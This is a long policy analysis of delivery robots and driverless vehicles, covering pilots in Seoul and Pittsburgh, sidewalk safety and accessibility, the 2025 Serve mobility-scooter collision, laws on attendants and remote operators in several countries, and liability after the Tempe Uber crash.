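The delivery robots that researchers observed in two Seoul districts were just over 70 cm tall, so customers had to reach down into them. Someone in a wheelchair may be able to get to such a robot but not lift a heavy bag out. With a road delivery vehicle, the customer may have to carry a week's groceries in from the kerb. A safety operator could help, but would have to park the vehicle first.

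Baemin's robotics head, Kim Byoung-oh, told Jeon (전) in August 2026 that customers liked the contact-free service and its consistent quality. But some people were reluctant to come down to the ground floor even when delivery was free, and the number of users grew more slowly than the company wanted. Discounts may persuade some customers who find the stairs a nuisance, but they don't help people who cannot use them.

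Kim said robots can already ride lifts and get through shared entrance doors. Installing the technology in real buildings is harder. It requires cooperation from construction companies and may cost residents money. Until buildings have it, a courier remains more accessible for many customers.

### What Baemin's survey measures

In Baemin's survey of about 1,400 robot delivery users, which Lee reported in December, 93% said they were satisfied and 95% said they intended to use the service again. If the respondents were a random sample of users, the margin of error on the 93% would be about 1.3 percentage points.

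The larger problem is that the survey, which Baemin ran itself, included only people who had chosen a robot. Suppose 1,000 people see the robot option, 300 use it and 279 of those are satisfied. The satisfaction rate is 93% whether the other 700 all preferred a courier or 100 of them could not get downstairs.

Baemin has also made collection easier with a compartment that unlocks electronically, sensors that detect when the customer has taken the order, and app alerts and voice messages. These features help people who can reach the robot. Judging the whole service would also require knowing how many orders fail, arrive spoiled or need a courier to finish the trip.

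High user satisfaction does not guarantee high demand either. *Sharing the Sidewalk* (Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues, 2023) reports that residents placed only nine orders during a six-month pilot in Pittsburgh in 2021, so the robot company Kiwibot sent its robots on about 1,400 simulated deliveries. Part of the reason for the low demand may be that the only partners were a library, a small pharmacy and a food truck.

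### Hidden attendants and busy shops

Some customers think the robot they are using is unattended when an attendant is nearby. In *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) describe more than 120 hours of fieldwork in the two Seoul districts. They walked with the robots and interviewed field operators, staff at 15 businesses and more than 30 other people who regularly shared the streets with the robots.

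Company employees in ordinary clothes followed the robots with phones and controllers. At the handover, they hid in nearby buildings and came out only if the customer was struggling. A high delivery success rate in such a pilot would be partly due to these employees, so a city that used that rate to predict how well unattended robots would serve customers would probably be too optimistic. However, one building manager who saw "a young guy following along" assumed it was a test day, which suggests that employees may not have followed every robot.

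Shops also took on some of the courier's work. Staff had to go outside to load the robots, split large orders between several machines and watch an app that was separate from their normal ordering system. If they opened the lid too late, the app kept beeping and someone called them. Riders could balance an awkward order on their laps or hang drinks from the handlebars, but robots could not. Some shops stopped accepting robot orders when they were busy.

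Kim told Jeon that robot delivery would not be a good service if it created new work for restaurant owners. Baemin currently uses robots to deliver from its own shops and is testing how restaurants would cope before it expands.

### What a voice through a speaker can do

A remote operator can use the robot's speaker to ask someone to step aside, tell a child not to climb on the robot or warn a person who is pulling at the lid. The operator can also save the video and call the police, but cannot physically stop a thief. A robot that is on its side stays there until someone lifts it.

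The Pittsburgh pilot recorded 17 incidents involving other people. Seven people kicked a robot, and three flipped one over or threw it into a dumpster. There were also three cases of vandalism, one collision with a vehicle and one with a seated café customer. The total is probably incomplete because it comes from reports by residents and Kiwibot's operators.

Kiwibot's robot weighed about 15 kg empty, so one person could lift it. Baemin's newest robot weighs just under 100 kg, which makes it much harder to steal or throw, but also much harder for a helpful passer-by to pick up.

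Some people object to the robots on principle, and a polite message is unlikely to change their minds. Philadelphia police arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, on 14 October 2026 for blocking a delivery robot (Sottile, 2026, *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*). Marvin had regularly stood in front of the robots for a few minutes, and said she had thought she had "more rights than the robot did". A remote operator can try to steer around a protester, but may have to wait if the sidewalk is narrow.

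Many robots already play recorded messages. Robots in Seoul honked or played a message saying they were making a delivery and asking to pass. Cheon and Shin found that the robots used these sounds almost only for people and drove silently around dogs, signs and boxes. A recording works only if the person can hear it, understand it and move. A remote operator can at least notice that someone has not responded and try another route.

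### Help from strangers

Passers-by often do a field team's job by helping robots that get stuck. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues, 2024) analysed 117 TikTok videos and 2,067 comments. In 14 cases, a robot could not continue by itself, and passers-by helped in 13 of them. Seven people pushed the robot, and six pressed a crossing button or removed an obstacle.

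The 93% figure may overstate how often stuck robots get help, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "delivery robot lost", and people are more likely to post a rescue than a robot sitting alone for half an hour. At least 11 of the 13 helpers were filming or knew that someone else was. In Pittsburgh, one woman lifted a robot out of a crack, but a man walking past another stuck robot posed his dog beside it for a photograph and didn't help.

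The Pittsburgh robots gave people little sign that they needed help. A remote operator could ask for help and explain what to do, which would also reduce the risk of someone pushing a robot the wrong way. Thanking people helps too. In the TikTok videos, all eight people a robot thanked replied politely.

A company that depends on this goodwill is getting free labour, which some commenters objected to. It also cannot count on anyone being there late at night. A Seoul shopkeeper said that when a parked bike blocked a robot's way, the robot waited until someone moved the bike. If a bike blocks a curb ramp, a remote operator can look for another ramp, but a wheelchair user may be stuck behind the same bike while the robot takes up the space around it.

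### Who moves aside

The most detailed measurements come from Northern Arizona University, where Starship robots travelled at 4 mph (6 km/h) on paths shared with pedestrians and cyclists. For *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022) filmed ten sites over five days. They measured post-encroachment time, the time between one path user leaving a spot and another reaching it. A shorter time means the two came closer to colliding.

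The researchers recorded only encounters with a gap of five seconds or less and excluded those that people had started deliberately. The table covers the 192 encounters that involved pedestrians or cyclists.

| Gap | Researchers' label | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s or less | Dangerous conflict | 38 | 2 |
| More than 1.5 s, up to 3 s | Moderate conflict | 54 | 12 |
| More than 3 s, up to 5 s | Normal interaction | 77 | 9 |

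The word "dangerous" may overstate the risk, because a robot moving at 4 mph covers 2.7 m in 1.5 seconds, and people on a busy path often pass each other with less room than that. The researchers call their thresholds somewhat arbitrary. But twelve pedestrian encounters had a gap of zero, meaning that the robot and the person collided or that part of the person's body was directly above the robot.

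In 113 of the 169 pedestrian encounters, or about two-thirds, the pedestrian swerved, stopped or changed speed. In dangerous conflicts, all ten pedestrians who reached the meeting point before the robot swerved. Many people therefore had to adjust their movements for a delivery they had not ordered, although robots also gave way in some encounters.

Cheon and Shin saw a more one-sided pattern in Seoul, where people usually gave way and robots rarely did. They call this "robot privilege". In the business district, office workers looking at their phones often noticed the knee-high robots only at the last moment. The researchers' earlier paper on the same fieldwork, *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2025), also describes people touching the robots freely and opening the lids of those parked outside restaurants.

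Experience as a customer may affect how people feel about making way for a robot. In a survey by Gehrke and colleagues on the same campus, frequent users of robot delivery tended to be more comfortable with having to avoid one. A survey of customers may therefore overstate how comfortable other people on the sidewalk are.

Moving aside can be difficult or impossible for someone with limited mobility. One video in Yu and colleagues' collection shows an elderly woman on a mobility scooter who has to stop and find a way around a robot. One commenter asked why she couldn't give way, while two others thought the robot should have.

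A small difference in where a robot stops can determine whether a wheelchair user can get past. The robots in one of the Seoul districts were 55 cm wide. If one stops at the edge of a 1.5 m sidewalk, it leaves 95 cm, just over the 36-inch (91 cm) minimum for a wheelchair route under US accessibility standards. If it stops in the middle, it leaves less than 50 cm on each side. A remote operator may therefore help a wheelchair user more by moving a stuck robot half a metre than by spending the same time trying to restart the delivery.

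### The mobility-scooter collision

On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood, California, when a Serve robot repeatedly moved into his path. Chaney accelerated to get around it, but the robot cut across and stopped, and the scooter hit it. Chaney said the scooter had malfunctioned since the collision, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025).

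Chaney also said the robot backed into him after the collision, as ABC7 Los Angeles reported in *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025). Serve denied this, according to the entertainment site Soap Central.

Serve said its system for predicting people's movements and yielding to them "instead caused the robot to impede their way". The robot then sensed someone close by and stopped completely, which Serve described as its fail-safe state. One plausible explanation is that the robot predicted the scooter would go one way and moved the other, but the rider had chosen that side too, as happens when two people meet in a corridor. People usually settle this with a glance or a word, which the robot could not do.

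The safe stop probably made the collision harder to avoid. If the rider takes one second to react, a scooter travelling at 6 km/h covers 1.7 m before it starts to brake, so it will hit a robot that cuts in and stops 1 m ahead. Stopping can therefore endanger someone following closely, even though it protects people in front of the robot.

The robot had been getting in Chaney's way for some time, and an attendant walking with it could have held it still while he passed. A remote operator could hardly have reacted in the final second, and could have held the robot still earlier only if the software had detected its mistake and requested help.

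The video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks. Some viewers accused Chaney of staging the collision, and he received death threats. Serve said it had designed and tested its robots to avoid obstructing disabled people, expressed regret and promised improvements. Chaney asked the company to set up an accessibility council, and the news aggregator Particle.news reported that Serve had pledged to do so. Such a council would be most useful if its members could test new software before Serve deployed it, since this fault lay in a feature meant to help pedestrians.

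### Emergency crews

Within days of the collision, someone filmed another Serve robot blocking a Los Angeles fire truck responding to an emergency in Hollywood, according to Disability Scoop. Three years earlier, a Serve robot had rolled through a taped-off crime scene, according to the AI Incident Database's entry on Serve Robotics.

An attendant would probably have recognised both situations at once and could have pulled the robot back. A remote operator could also have recognised police tape, but only while watching that robot's video. The crew on the scene may not know which company to call, and once they get through, someone still has to find the right robot. A firefighter could lift a 15 kg robot out of the way faster than that, but a 100 kg machine with its brakes on would be hard to move, so a clearly marked brake release would be useful.

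In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a federal bill to improve coordination between robotaxi companies and emergency crews. It would require companies to provide standard emergency procedures. It would also establish a 24-hour hotline and let officials digitally block driverless vehicles from an area, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Waymo supports the bill.

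The same tools could help with delivery robots. A digital barrier could have kept the robot out of the taped-off crime scene if police had had time to set it up. It would help less when a stopped robot is already blocking a fire truck. A hotline also needs enough staff to answer calls, as the San Francisco blackout showed.

### Waiting for a field team

A broken-down robot's wait for help depends heavily on the size of the service area. In the Pittsburgh pilot, a Kiwibot employee stayed in the neighbourhood and could walk to a stuck robot. When two boys surrounded and pushed the robots one afternoon, an employee arrived after a minute or two.

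Such response times are hard to maintain as a service grows. One of the Seoul districts covered only 0.18 km², so an attendant could walk to most breakdowns within a few minutes. Baemin now delivers up to about 2.5 km from its shop, and a full circle with that radius covers more than 100 times the area of that district.

If one field worker waits at the centre of a circular area and breakdowns are equally likely everywhere, the average straight-line distance to a breakdown is two-thirds of the radius. When Baemin increased its radius from 1.5 km to 2.5 km, the average trip under these assumptions, cycling at 15 km/h, would have grown from four minutes to nearly seven, and the longest from six minutes to ten. Real streets are less direct, and the remote operator may spend several minutes trying other solutions before sending the worker.

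A breakdown can also leave a customer waiting. A courier with a flat tyre can often finish the delivery on foot, and an attendant could carry the order from a broken robot. A field worker could do the same, but the food may be cold by the time they reach the robot. Some breakdowns also leave debris to clear up. In March 2026, a Serve robot reportedly crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago after failing to detect the glass, according to the AI Incident Database.

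A company can reduce breakdowns by avoiding difficult streets, but then residents who already have the worst sidewalks may be the last to get robot deliveries. Kiwibot found much of Pittsburgh's Garfield neighbourhood too hard to navigate because its sidewalks were cracked, blocked or missing. Streetsblog USA's *Pedestrian Delivery Robots Have a Lot of the Same Challenges as Pedestrians* (2022) reported that broken pavement and speeding drivers caused trouble for robots across the wider US pilot, which covered Pittsburgh and three other places.

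Bad weather puts the most strain on field teams. On a snowy evening, a company may get more orders and more breakdowns while its field team is travelling most slowly. Kim wants Baemin's robots to take orders in weather that keeps riders off the road, but said engineers are still working to make the robots drive reliably in it. Kiwibot kept its robots indoors during heavy rain and snow. In an Estonian study that Weinberg and colleagues cite, many robots got stuck in heavy snow, and pedestrians freed some of them.

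## What the law requires: presence, remote control or neither

Most laws on delivery robots and driverless vehicles require either a person to be present or someone who can oversee the machine remotely. Some places require neither. Timar-Wilcox (2026) reported in *Minneapolis to consider requiring drivers in automated cars* that Minnesota has no regulations specific to autonomous vehicles, so no state rule requires Waymo to keep drivers in the cars it tests there. Recent laws and bills also set terms for remote staff, such as where they work and how quickly they must respond.

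| Place and machines | What the rule demands of people | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, sidewalk robots | Stay within 30 feet during tests | In force |
| California, road deliveries (AB 33) | Ride in the vehicle | Failed |
| Minneapolis, robotaxis | Sit within reach of the controls | Vetoed |
| South Korea, sidewalk robots | Manage the robots from a distance | In force |
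| Japan, sidewalk robots | Operate the robots from a distance | In force |
| Germany, road vehicles | Approve manoeuvres remotely, or drive remotely | In force |
| California, road vehicles (SB 1246) | Answer requests immediately; send technicians | Starts July 2028 |
| District of Columbia, robotaxis | Meet limits on ratios and hours, if the agency sets them | Proposed |

### Thirty feet in San Francisco

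In May 2017, San Francisco supervisor Norman Yee proposed banning delivery robots from sidewalks. The concern, according to *High-Tech Haven San Francisco May Kick Delivery Robots to the Curb* (Darrow, 2017), was that they would obstruct elderly people, children and people with disabilities. That December the city adopted testing permits instead. Section 794 of the San Francisco Public Works Code states that "a human operator shall remain within 30 feet of the Autonomous Delivery Device" throughout a test.

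The section does not specify what the operator must be able to do. Applicants have to explain to the city how to bring the robot to a full stop, but the operator does not have to carry a remote stop or keep watching the robot. An operator 30 feet (about 9 m) behind a robot moving at the legal maximum of 3 mph (5 km/h) would need more than five seconds to catch up at a jog of 3 m/s, and the robot would travel another 7 m in that time. The section also doesn't require a separate operator for each robot, so one person could presumably cover all three robots that a permit allows, as long as the robots stayed close together.

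The permit's other conditions restrict companies more than the attendant requirement does. A permit lasts 180 days, with up to two 90-day extensions, and the city allows only nine robots in total at any time. The robots must stay in certain districts zoned for production, design and repair, and the code prohibits any use other than testing. A company could not run an ordinary delivery service on these terms even if it paid an attendant for every robot.

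### A human on board in California

California's AB 33 would have banned most driverless deliveries by road. Its last version, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 33* (2025), prohibited delivering commercial goods to homes or businesses "through the operation of an autonomous vehicle without a human safety operator". The operator would have needed training in running the vehicle and shutting it off, as well as every qualification legally required to drive that type of vehicle. The fine would have been $10,000 for a first violation and $25,000 for each later one. An earlier draft exempted restaurant meals, but the last version did not.

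The ban itself did not specify where the operator had to be. Supporters presented it as an on-board rule, and a clause ordering a later review described the operator as "physically present in the vehicle". A company using remote drivers might still have challenged that reading in court. Under an on-board rule, a company using pods without seats would have had to redesign them or stop using them for deliveries in the state.

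The bill also made the ban hard to lift. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had to report on safety and employment by 2031 or five years after testing began, whichever was later, and recommend whether to keep the requirement. Even if the report favoured driverless deliveries, the DMV could permit them only if the legislature passed another law, and no sooner than a year after a legislative hearing.

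The Assembly approved AB 33 by 57 votes to 7 (California State Assembly, 2025). In September 2025 the bill went to the Senate's inactive file, where bills wait without a vote. The two-year session has since closed, as Newton (2026) reported in *Streetsblog Legislative Update*, so AB 33 can no longer pass and supporters would need a new bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed two similar bills for heavier vehicles. One of them, AB 316 in 2023, covered autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), from UPS delivery vans to the largest trucks, according to Fortune (2023). The Office of the Governor's *AB 316 Veto Message* (2023) called the bill "unnecessary" on the grounds that existing law gave the state enough authority to regulate these vehicles.

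AB 2286 followed in 2024 and was more explicit than AB 33. It would have banned heavy autonomous vehicles "without a human safety operator physically present in the vehicle". In *AB 2286 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that 35 jurisdictions had authorised testing such vehicles and that only California actively prohibited them. He preferred the rules the DMV was then drafting, and said the bill's backers had not accepted amendments from the governor's office. His argument is about which branch of government should write the rules, and the message does not discuss whether a safety operator prevents crashes.

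### Permits for driverless trucks

After the vetoes, the DMV's own regulations still barred driverless heavy trucks from California's roads. In April 2026 the DMV adopted rules that allow them. The 2024 draft, which Newsom described in a veto message, would have moved companies to driverless operation in stages, with minimum testing periods and mileage. It would also have restricted heavy trucks to roads with speed limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, which would have excluded most residential streets.

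Under a staged permit, an operator stays on board as a safeguard while the company gathers evidence, and leaves once the regulator accepts it. AB 33 would have required an operator on board until legislators voted to change the law.

On 5 August 2026 the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, sued the DMV and other state agencies and asked the court to stop the DMV from enforcing the rules. The union argues that the rules pose "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of union jobs, according to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026).

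The Teamsters' legal claim is narrower than their political one. They say the DMV skipped a required study of the rules' economic impact, and R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026), an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, concedes that this point "may have merit". A win might only delay driverless trucks, since the DMV could do the study and adopt the rules again. It would not require a person in delivery vans under 10,000 pounds, which the truck rules do not cover.

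### The Minneapolis veto

In September 2026, four Minneapolis council members proposed requiring a licensed driver in every robotaxi. The driver would have served as a "safety monitor" with "immediate access to controls for steering, braking, and acceleration", according to *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026). Companies would have had to pay the monitor at least the minimum wage.

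This wording is more precise than San Francisco's or AB 33's because it puts the person within reach of the controls. But the Tempe operator also had the controls within reach and was watching a television show. None of the published wording specifies how a company should keep the monitor attentive.

The council passed the ordinance, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, calling it a back-door ban on companies like Waymo. Seven council members voted on 15 October to override the veto, two short of the nine they needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Supporters said they would try again.

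A proposed Minnesota state permit would have required a safety operator "whenever passengers or goods are being transported", according to a summary from the Minnesota House of Representatives. The operator would have had to be able to drive the vehicle manually or shut it off. An empty van returning to its depot apparently would not have needed anyone on board, although it could hit a pedestrian just as easily as a full one. The regulations stalled in a House committee in March, according to KAXE's *Self-driving car regulations stall in Minnesota House committee* (2026).

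### From attendants to remote managers

Companies testing delivery robots under South Korea's regulatory sandbox, a scheme that exempts trials from ordinary rules, originally had to send one attendant with each robot. Robot makers complained that this made it hard to run more robots and collect data. In July 2022 the industry ministry announced that a company capable of full remote control could instead name a remote manager, who could be responsible for several robots, as Lee Junhyung reported in *Government to Lift Delivery Robot Regulations*.

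Changes to two laws made this permanent in late 2023. A robot that passes a safety certification now counts as a pedestrian and may use sidewalks. It can weigh up to 500 kg and travel at up to 15 km/h, though heavier robots have lower speed limits. Its operator must carry insurance. The state now relies on checking the robot before it goes out, rather than on a person walking beside it. Baemin could not have had one operator cover more than 20 robots if each had still needed a person beside it.

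Japan's Road Traffic Act has had a category for "remotely operated small vehicles" since April 2023. They follow pedestrian rules, travel at no more than 6 km/h and can be up to 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm high. The company must notify the prefecture's public safety commission before it starts operating them. Each robot also needs an emergency stop button, so a passer-by can stop it without waiting for the remote operator. This replaces part of what an attendant would do, but only if someone is nearby and knows what the button is for.

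Germany has separate rules for remote assistance and remote driving on roads. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes and switch off its driving software from a distance. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously, because the vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The law also confines vehicles to approved operating areas. A cabless truck like the one Einride runs for Lidl can fit these rules.

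A separate German ordinance has allowed remote driving since December 2025, for an initial five years. A person at a control station drives the vehicle, again only in approved areas. Labour costs differ because a remote driver can steer only one vehicle at a time, while a technical supervisor may be able to cover several.

Many US states have laws on "personal delivery devices", the usual legal term for sidewalk robots. Virginia passed the first in 2017. The laws differ subtly in the human oversight they require. Washington state requires an operator to be controlling or monitoring the robot, while Texas requires only that a person working for the company have the capability to monitor or control it. An operator who waits for alerts from 20 robots clearly has that capability, but it is debatable whether they are "monitoring" a robot whose video they are not watching. States also differ widely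 in the machines they allow. Pennsylvania permits robots of up to 550 pounds (250 kg) before cargo, at up to 12 mph (19 km/h) in pedestrian areas and 25 mph (40 km/h) on roads.

### Who decides at a crossing

A regulator can also require human control only at the riskiest points of a trip. *Navigating the Last Mile* found that some authorities make an operator take over whenever a robot crosses a road. If the operator has to drive, the crossing is subject to the weaknesses of remote driving. If the operator only has to approve the crossing, the software can still brake for a car, but a hurried operator may approve every crossing without much thought.

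San Francisco's code requires the robot to obey traffic signals but does not specify whether a person or the software makes the decision. South Korea's certification tests how the robot uses a crosswalk. Certification alone would not have prevented the collision in Songdo, where a remote operator had taken the robot across. A crossing rule therefore needs to apply to the operator too.

### Terms for remote staff

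California's SB 1246, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, sets the most detailed terms for remote staff of any law described here. It applies to road vehicles that run under DMV permits without a person inside, so it will probably not affect sidewalk robots. Under the final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a remote driver "shall be located within the United States" and must hold a licence valid in California for that type of vehicle.

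This restriction does not apply to remote assistants, so Waymo can keep using its staff in the Philippines. An earlier version also covered assistants and field technicians, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. The law's introductory findings still state that anyone giving a vehicle "remote input" should be in the United States to limit latency, but the binding section applies only to drivers. The narrower rule makes more technical sense because latency matters much more in remote driving than in remote assistance.

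Legislators also dropped a fixed ratio, which GovBuddy's summary of the bill describes as a minimum of one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles. For the 3,000 robotaxis Waymo had in February, that would have meant 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70. The final law requires enough staff to "immediately respond to all calls or incidents for which their support is requested".

Read literally, this requirement is stricter than any ratio, because even a well-staffed company cannot rule out waits when requests arrive at random. The law excuses a company if a wider telecommunications failure cuts off its vehicles, but not if the vehicles send too many requests at once, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco blackout. The DMV will have to decide how long a delay still counts as immediate.

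The DMV enforces the staffing rule mainly through permits. Before it renews a permit or expands where a company's vehicles may operate, the company must certify that it complies with the rule. The law exempts goods vehicles over 10,000 pounds from this certification, so driverless heavy trucks face a weaker check than delivery pods.

SB 1246 also makes field teams a legal requirement. A company must immediately send a "local incident technician" when a vehicle is stuck in traffic or when emergency officials ask for one. The DMV must set reasonable response times by July 2028. A court can fine the company up to $5,000 for each failure to send someone, and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician. One ambulance waited 40 minutes during the San Francisco blackout, and the larger fine would apply in a case like that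 only if officials had requested a technician within the first ten minutes.

Remote staff for a delivery pod without a steering wheel or pedals must be able to move it as officials direct, shut it down, or put it in neutral so that a crew can push it. The DMV cannot permit a pod that lacks these functions. Companies must also report technicians' response times every quarter, and the DMV will publish summaries for each manufacturer. Cities will not learn from these summaries how many vehicles each remote assistant covers or how often assistants give wrong answers.

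A revised District of Columbia robotaxi bill, dated 9 November 2026, would let the city's Department of For-Hire Vehicles set the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, limit operators' hours and require them to hold a driving licence, according to Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*. The bill contains no ratio. Leaving the number to the agency makes sense because a safe ratio changes as software improves and depends on whether staff watch the vehicles or only respond to requests for help. But the agency could set no limit, or set one without knowing how often vehicles request help.

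The bill would cap each company at 200 vehicles. At the ratio calculated for Waymo, about five assistants could cover a fleet of that size, while a minimum of one assistant for every three vehicles would require 67. Paid service is unlikely before 2028 even if the council passes the bill this year.

Senator Markey's proposed federal bill would set standards for remote assistance. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026) reported that in August 2026 states were still writing their rules without federal regulations. A company running trucks across state lines may therefore have to satisfy several definitions of the same remote worker.

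### The argument about safety

Supporters of presence rules want someone on board who can intervene when the software fails. After the first veto, Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, who led the California Labor Federation, called driverless trucks dangerous. AB 33's findings included a more specific concern, that complex algorithms can fail in ways nobody foresaw. This concern is reasonable because software that is confidently wrong doesn't alert a remote assistant. Whether a mandate makes deliveries safer depends on how often an attendant would catch these errors.

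Companies reply that requiring a person on board removes the reason for building the vehicle. Waymo called the Minneapolis proposal a "de facto ban". The industry also argues that driverless trucks can save lives, so keeping them off the road has a safety cost. After the 2024 veto, the head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association praised Newsom for letting the state's "safety experts" continue their work, according to Transport Topics' *California Gov. Newsom Again Vetoes Autonomous Truck Bill*. The strength of that argument depends on the data companies give those experts, and all seven companies that Markey questioned withheld how often their vehicles receive remote help.

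Disability advocates have mostly objected to robots blocking or hitting people on sidewalks. Toronto banned sidewalk robots in 2021 after its accessibility advisory committee warned about the danger to people with limited mobility or vision. Requiring an attendant would meet part of this objection, because the attendant could move a robot out of a wheelchair user's way. But the requirement would not help a blind pedestrian who walks into the robot before the attendant reacts. The attendant would also take up sidewalk space. The accessibility council that Mark Chaney asked Serve to set up would give disabled people influence over how the robots behave.

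Asia Economy's *Stop Immediately* (2026) reported in June that about 4,400 people had signed a petition to suspend delivery robots throughout Chicago until the city has proper safety tests and clear regulations. Chicago had already banned them from two downtown districts. A Starship director said that "friendly and polite" robots had become part of daily life in many communities, but this does not address the petition's complaint that people have to step aside.

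Cities tend to focus on stalled vehicles. Conklin (2026) argued for SB 1246 on behalf of California's city governments in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*. Existing law did not require companies to send anyone to the scene, which could leave local emergency crews to deal with a stalled vehicle. The concern about stalled vehicles is easier to substantiate than a claim about crashes, because people had to retrieve stalled cars by hand during the San Francisco blackout.

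Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* opposed the bill from a free-market position. The DMV had already taken public comment on three versions of its own rules, and the foundation objected to the bill's "rigid mandates". The final law addresses some of this criticism by dropping the ratio and leaving technicians' response times to the DMV, but its "immediately" standard is still rigid.

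### The argument about jobs

Unions openly say they want to protect jobs. Gonzalez Fletcher estimated that removing drivers from heavy vehicles would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in California. That estimate shows how many people could lose work if driverless vehicles replaced drivers throughout the industry, not how soon that might happen. Peter Finn of the Teamsters said investors in driverless vehicles wanted higher profits "at the expense of public safety and middle-class careers", according to The Trucker (2025). In Britain, the Independent Workers' Union, which represents couriers, has raised the same worry about sidewalk robots. Truck companies answer that they are short of drivers. A shortage would reduce the losses at first, but it would not protect drivers once automation had filled the vacancies.

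R Street accuses the Teamsters of using safety language to "conceal a labor protection argument". That is hard to reconcile with the union's lawsuit, which centres on the threat to jobs, or with AB 33's findings, which listed both road safety and drivers' livelihoods. R Street's objection to the remedy is stronger, because the union complains of a missing study but asks the court to throw out the rules altogether.

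R Street also points out that the early Teamsters accepted the motor vehicle and retrained drivers of horse teams. The comparison is limited because a motor truck still needed a driver. One remote worker may cover dozens of driverless vehicles, so retraining every driver as a remote assistant would produce far more assistants than companies need.

A rule's wording gives some indication of which aim it serves. AB 33 required a fully qualified driver, which would have protected both skilled jobs and the ability to take over. Minneapolis's minimum-wage clause has no direct safety purpose, although better pay might attract more reliable monitors. San Francisco asks permit applicants how they have considered labour disputes. The California Senate's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, names the service workers' union SEIU as the bill's source. The requirement to keep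 remote drivers in the United States protects jobs there as well as reducing latency.

If driverless deliveries proved safer without anyone on board, the safety argument for requiring a person would no longer hold, but drivers would still lose their jobs. The District of Columbia's bill would address those losses directly by giving rideshare drivers the right to bargain collectively and charging robotaxi companies 7.5 cents a mile. For the first three years, a quarter of the revenue left after administrative costs would pay to retrain displaced drivers. A city could fund similar help for couriers and van drivers whether or not it required anyone to travel with the goods.

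## Who is responsible when something goes wrong

When a delivery robot injures someone, the victim needs to know who will pay. A prosecutor has to decide whether anyone committed an offence, a regulator may expect a report, and an ambulance crew may need someone to move the robot. A law can settle one of these matters and leave the others open. The table gives the usual answers under ordinary negligence and traffic law. It omits reporting to regulators because that duty generally falls to the company.

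| Role | Who usually pays | Who risks a fine or prosecution | Who can help at the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site attendant | Employer or its insurer | The attendant, sometimes the company | The attendant |
| Remote driver | Employer or its insurer | The driver, if the authorities can identify and reach them; sometimes the company | The driver, by voice or remote control; a field team |
| Remote assistant | Company or its insurer | Mainly the company | The assistant, by voice; a field team |
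| Fleet monitor | Company or its insurer | Mainly the company | A field team |

The last two rows are the least certain, because courts have had little occasion to rule on remote assistants and fleet monitors.

### Who pays

In most legal systems, an employer has to pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause at work. An injured pedestrian can therefore claim from the delivery company whether the careless employee was walking beside the robot or working remotely. The claim becomes harder if no person made an obvious mistake. The pedestrian may then have to prove that the software was defective, which takes expert evidence and access to the company's data.

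Britain has removed much of this difficulty for road vehicles. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (Department for Transport, 2025) explains that, under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates the victim if an insured automated vehicle caused the collision while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The department adds that the policy may also need to cover remote human intervention. Otherwise, there could be a gap in cover while someone remotely steers a van around an obstacle.

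### The prosecution after Tempe

Uber settled with the husband and daughter of Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian its test car killed in Tempe, within two weeks of her death. The criminal case against the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, ended more than five years after the crash. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, according to Shepardson's *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

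The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyers asked for six months of unsupervised probation and said Uber should share the blame, partly because it had put her in the car without a second employee. They also said she had been looking at an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee, not at the television show playing on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, her employer's software was part of the distraction, although that would not have excused her from watching the road.

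Uber never faced charges. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, who reviewed the case because Maricopa County had a conflict of interest, found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. To convict a company, prosecutors usually have to tie the offence to its senior managers, which is harder than using video to show that an operator was looking down. The NTSB criticised decisions, such as removing the second operator, that several people at Uber, none of them in the car, had made over many months.

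### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with the Tempe crash and was written when it was still unclear whether Vasquez would face charges. The term describes a human operator who has limited control but absorbs the blame, protecting the technological system the way a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision.

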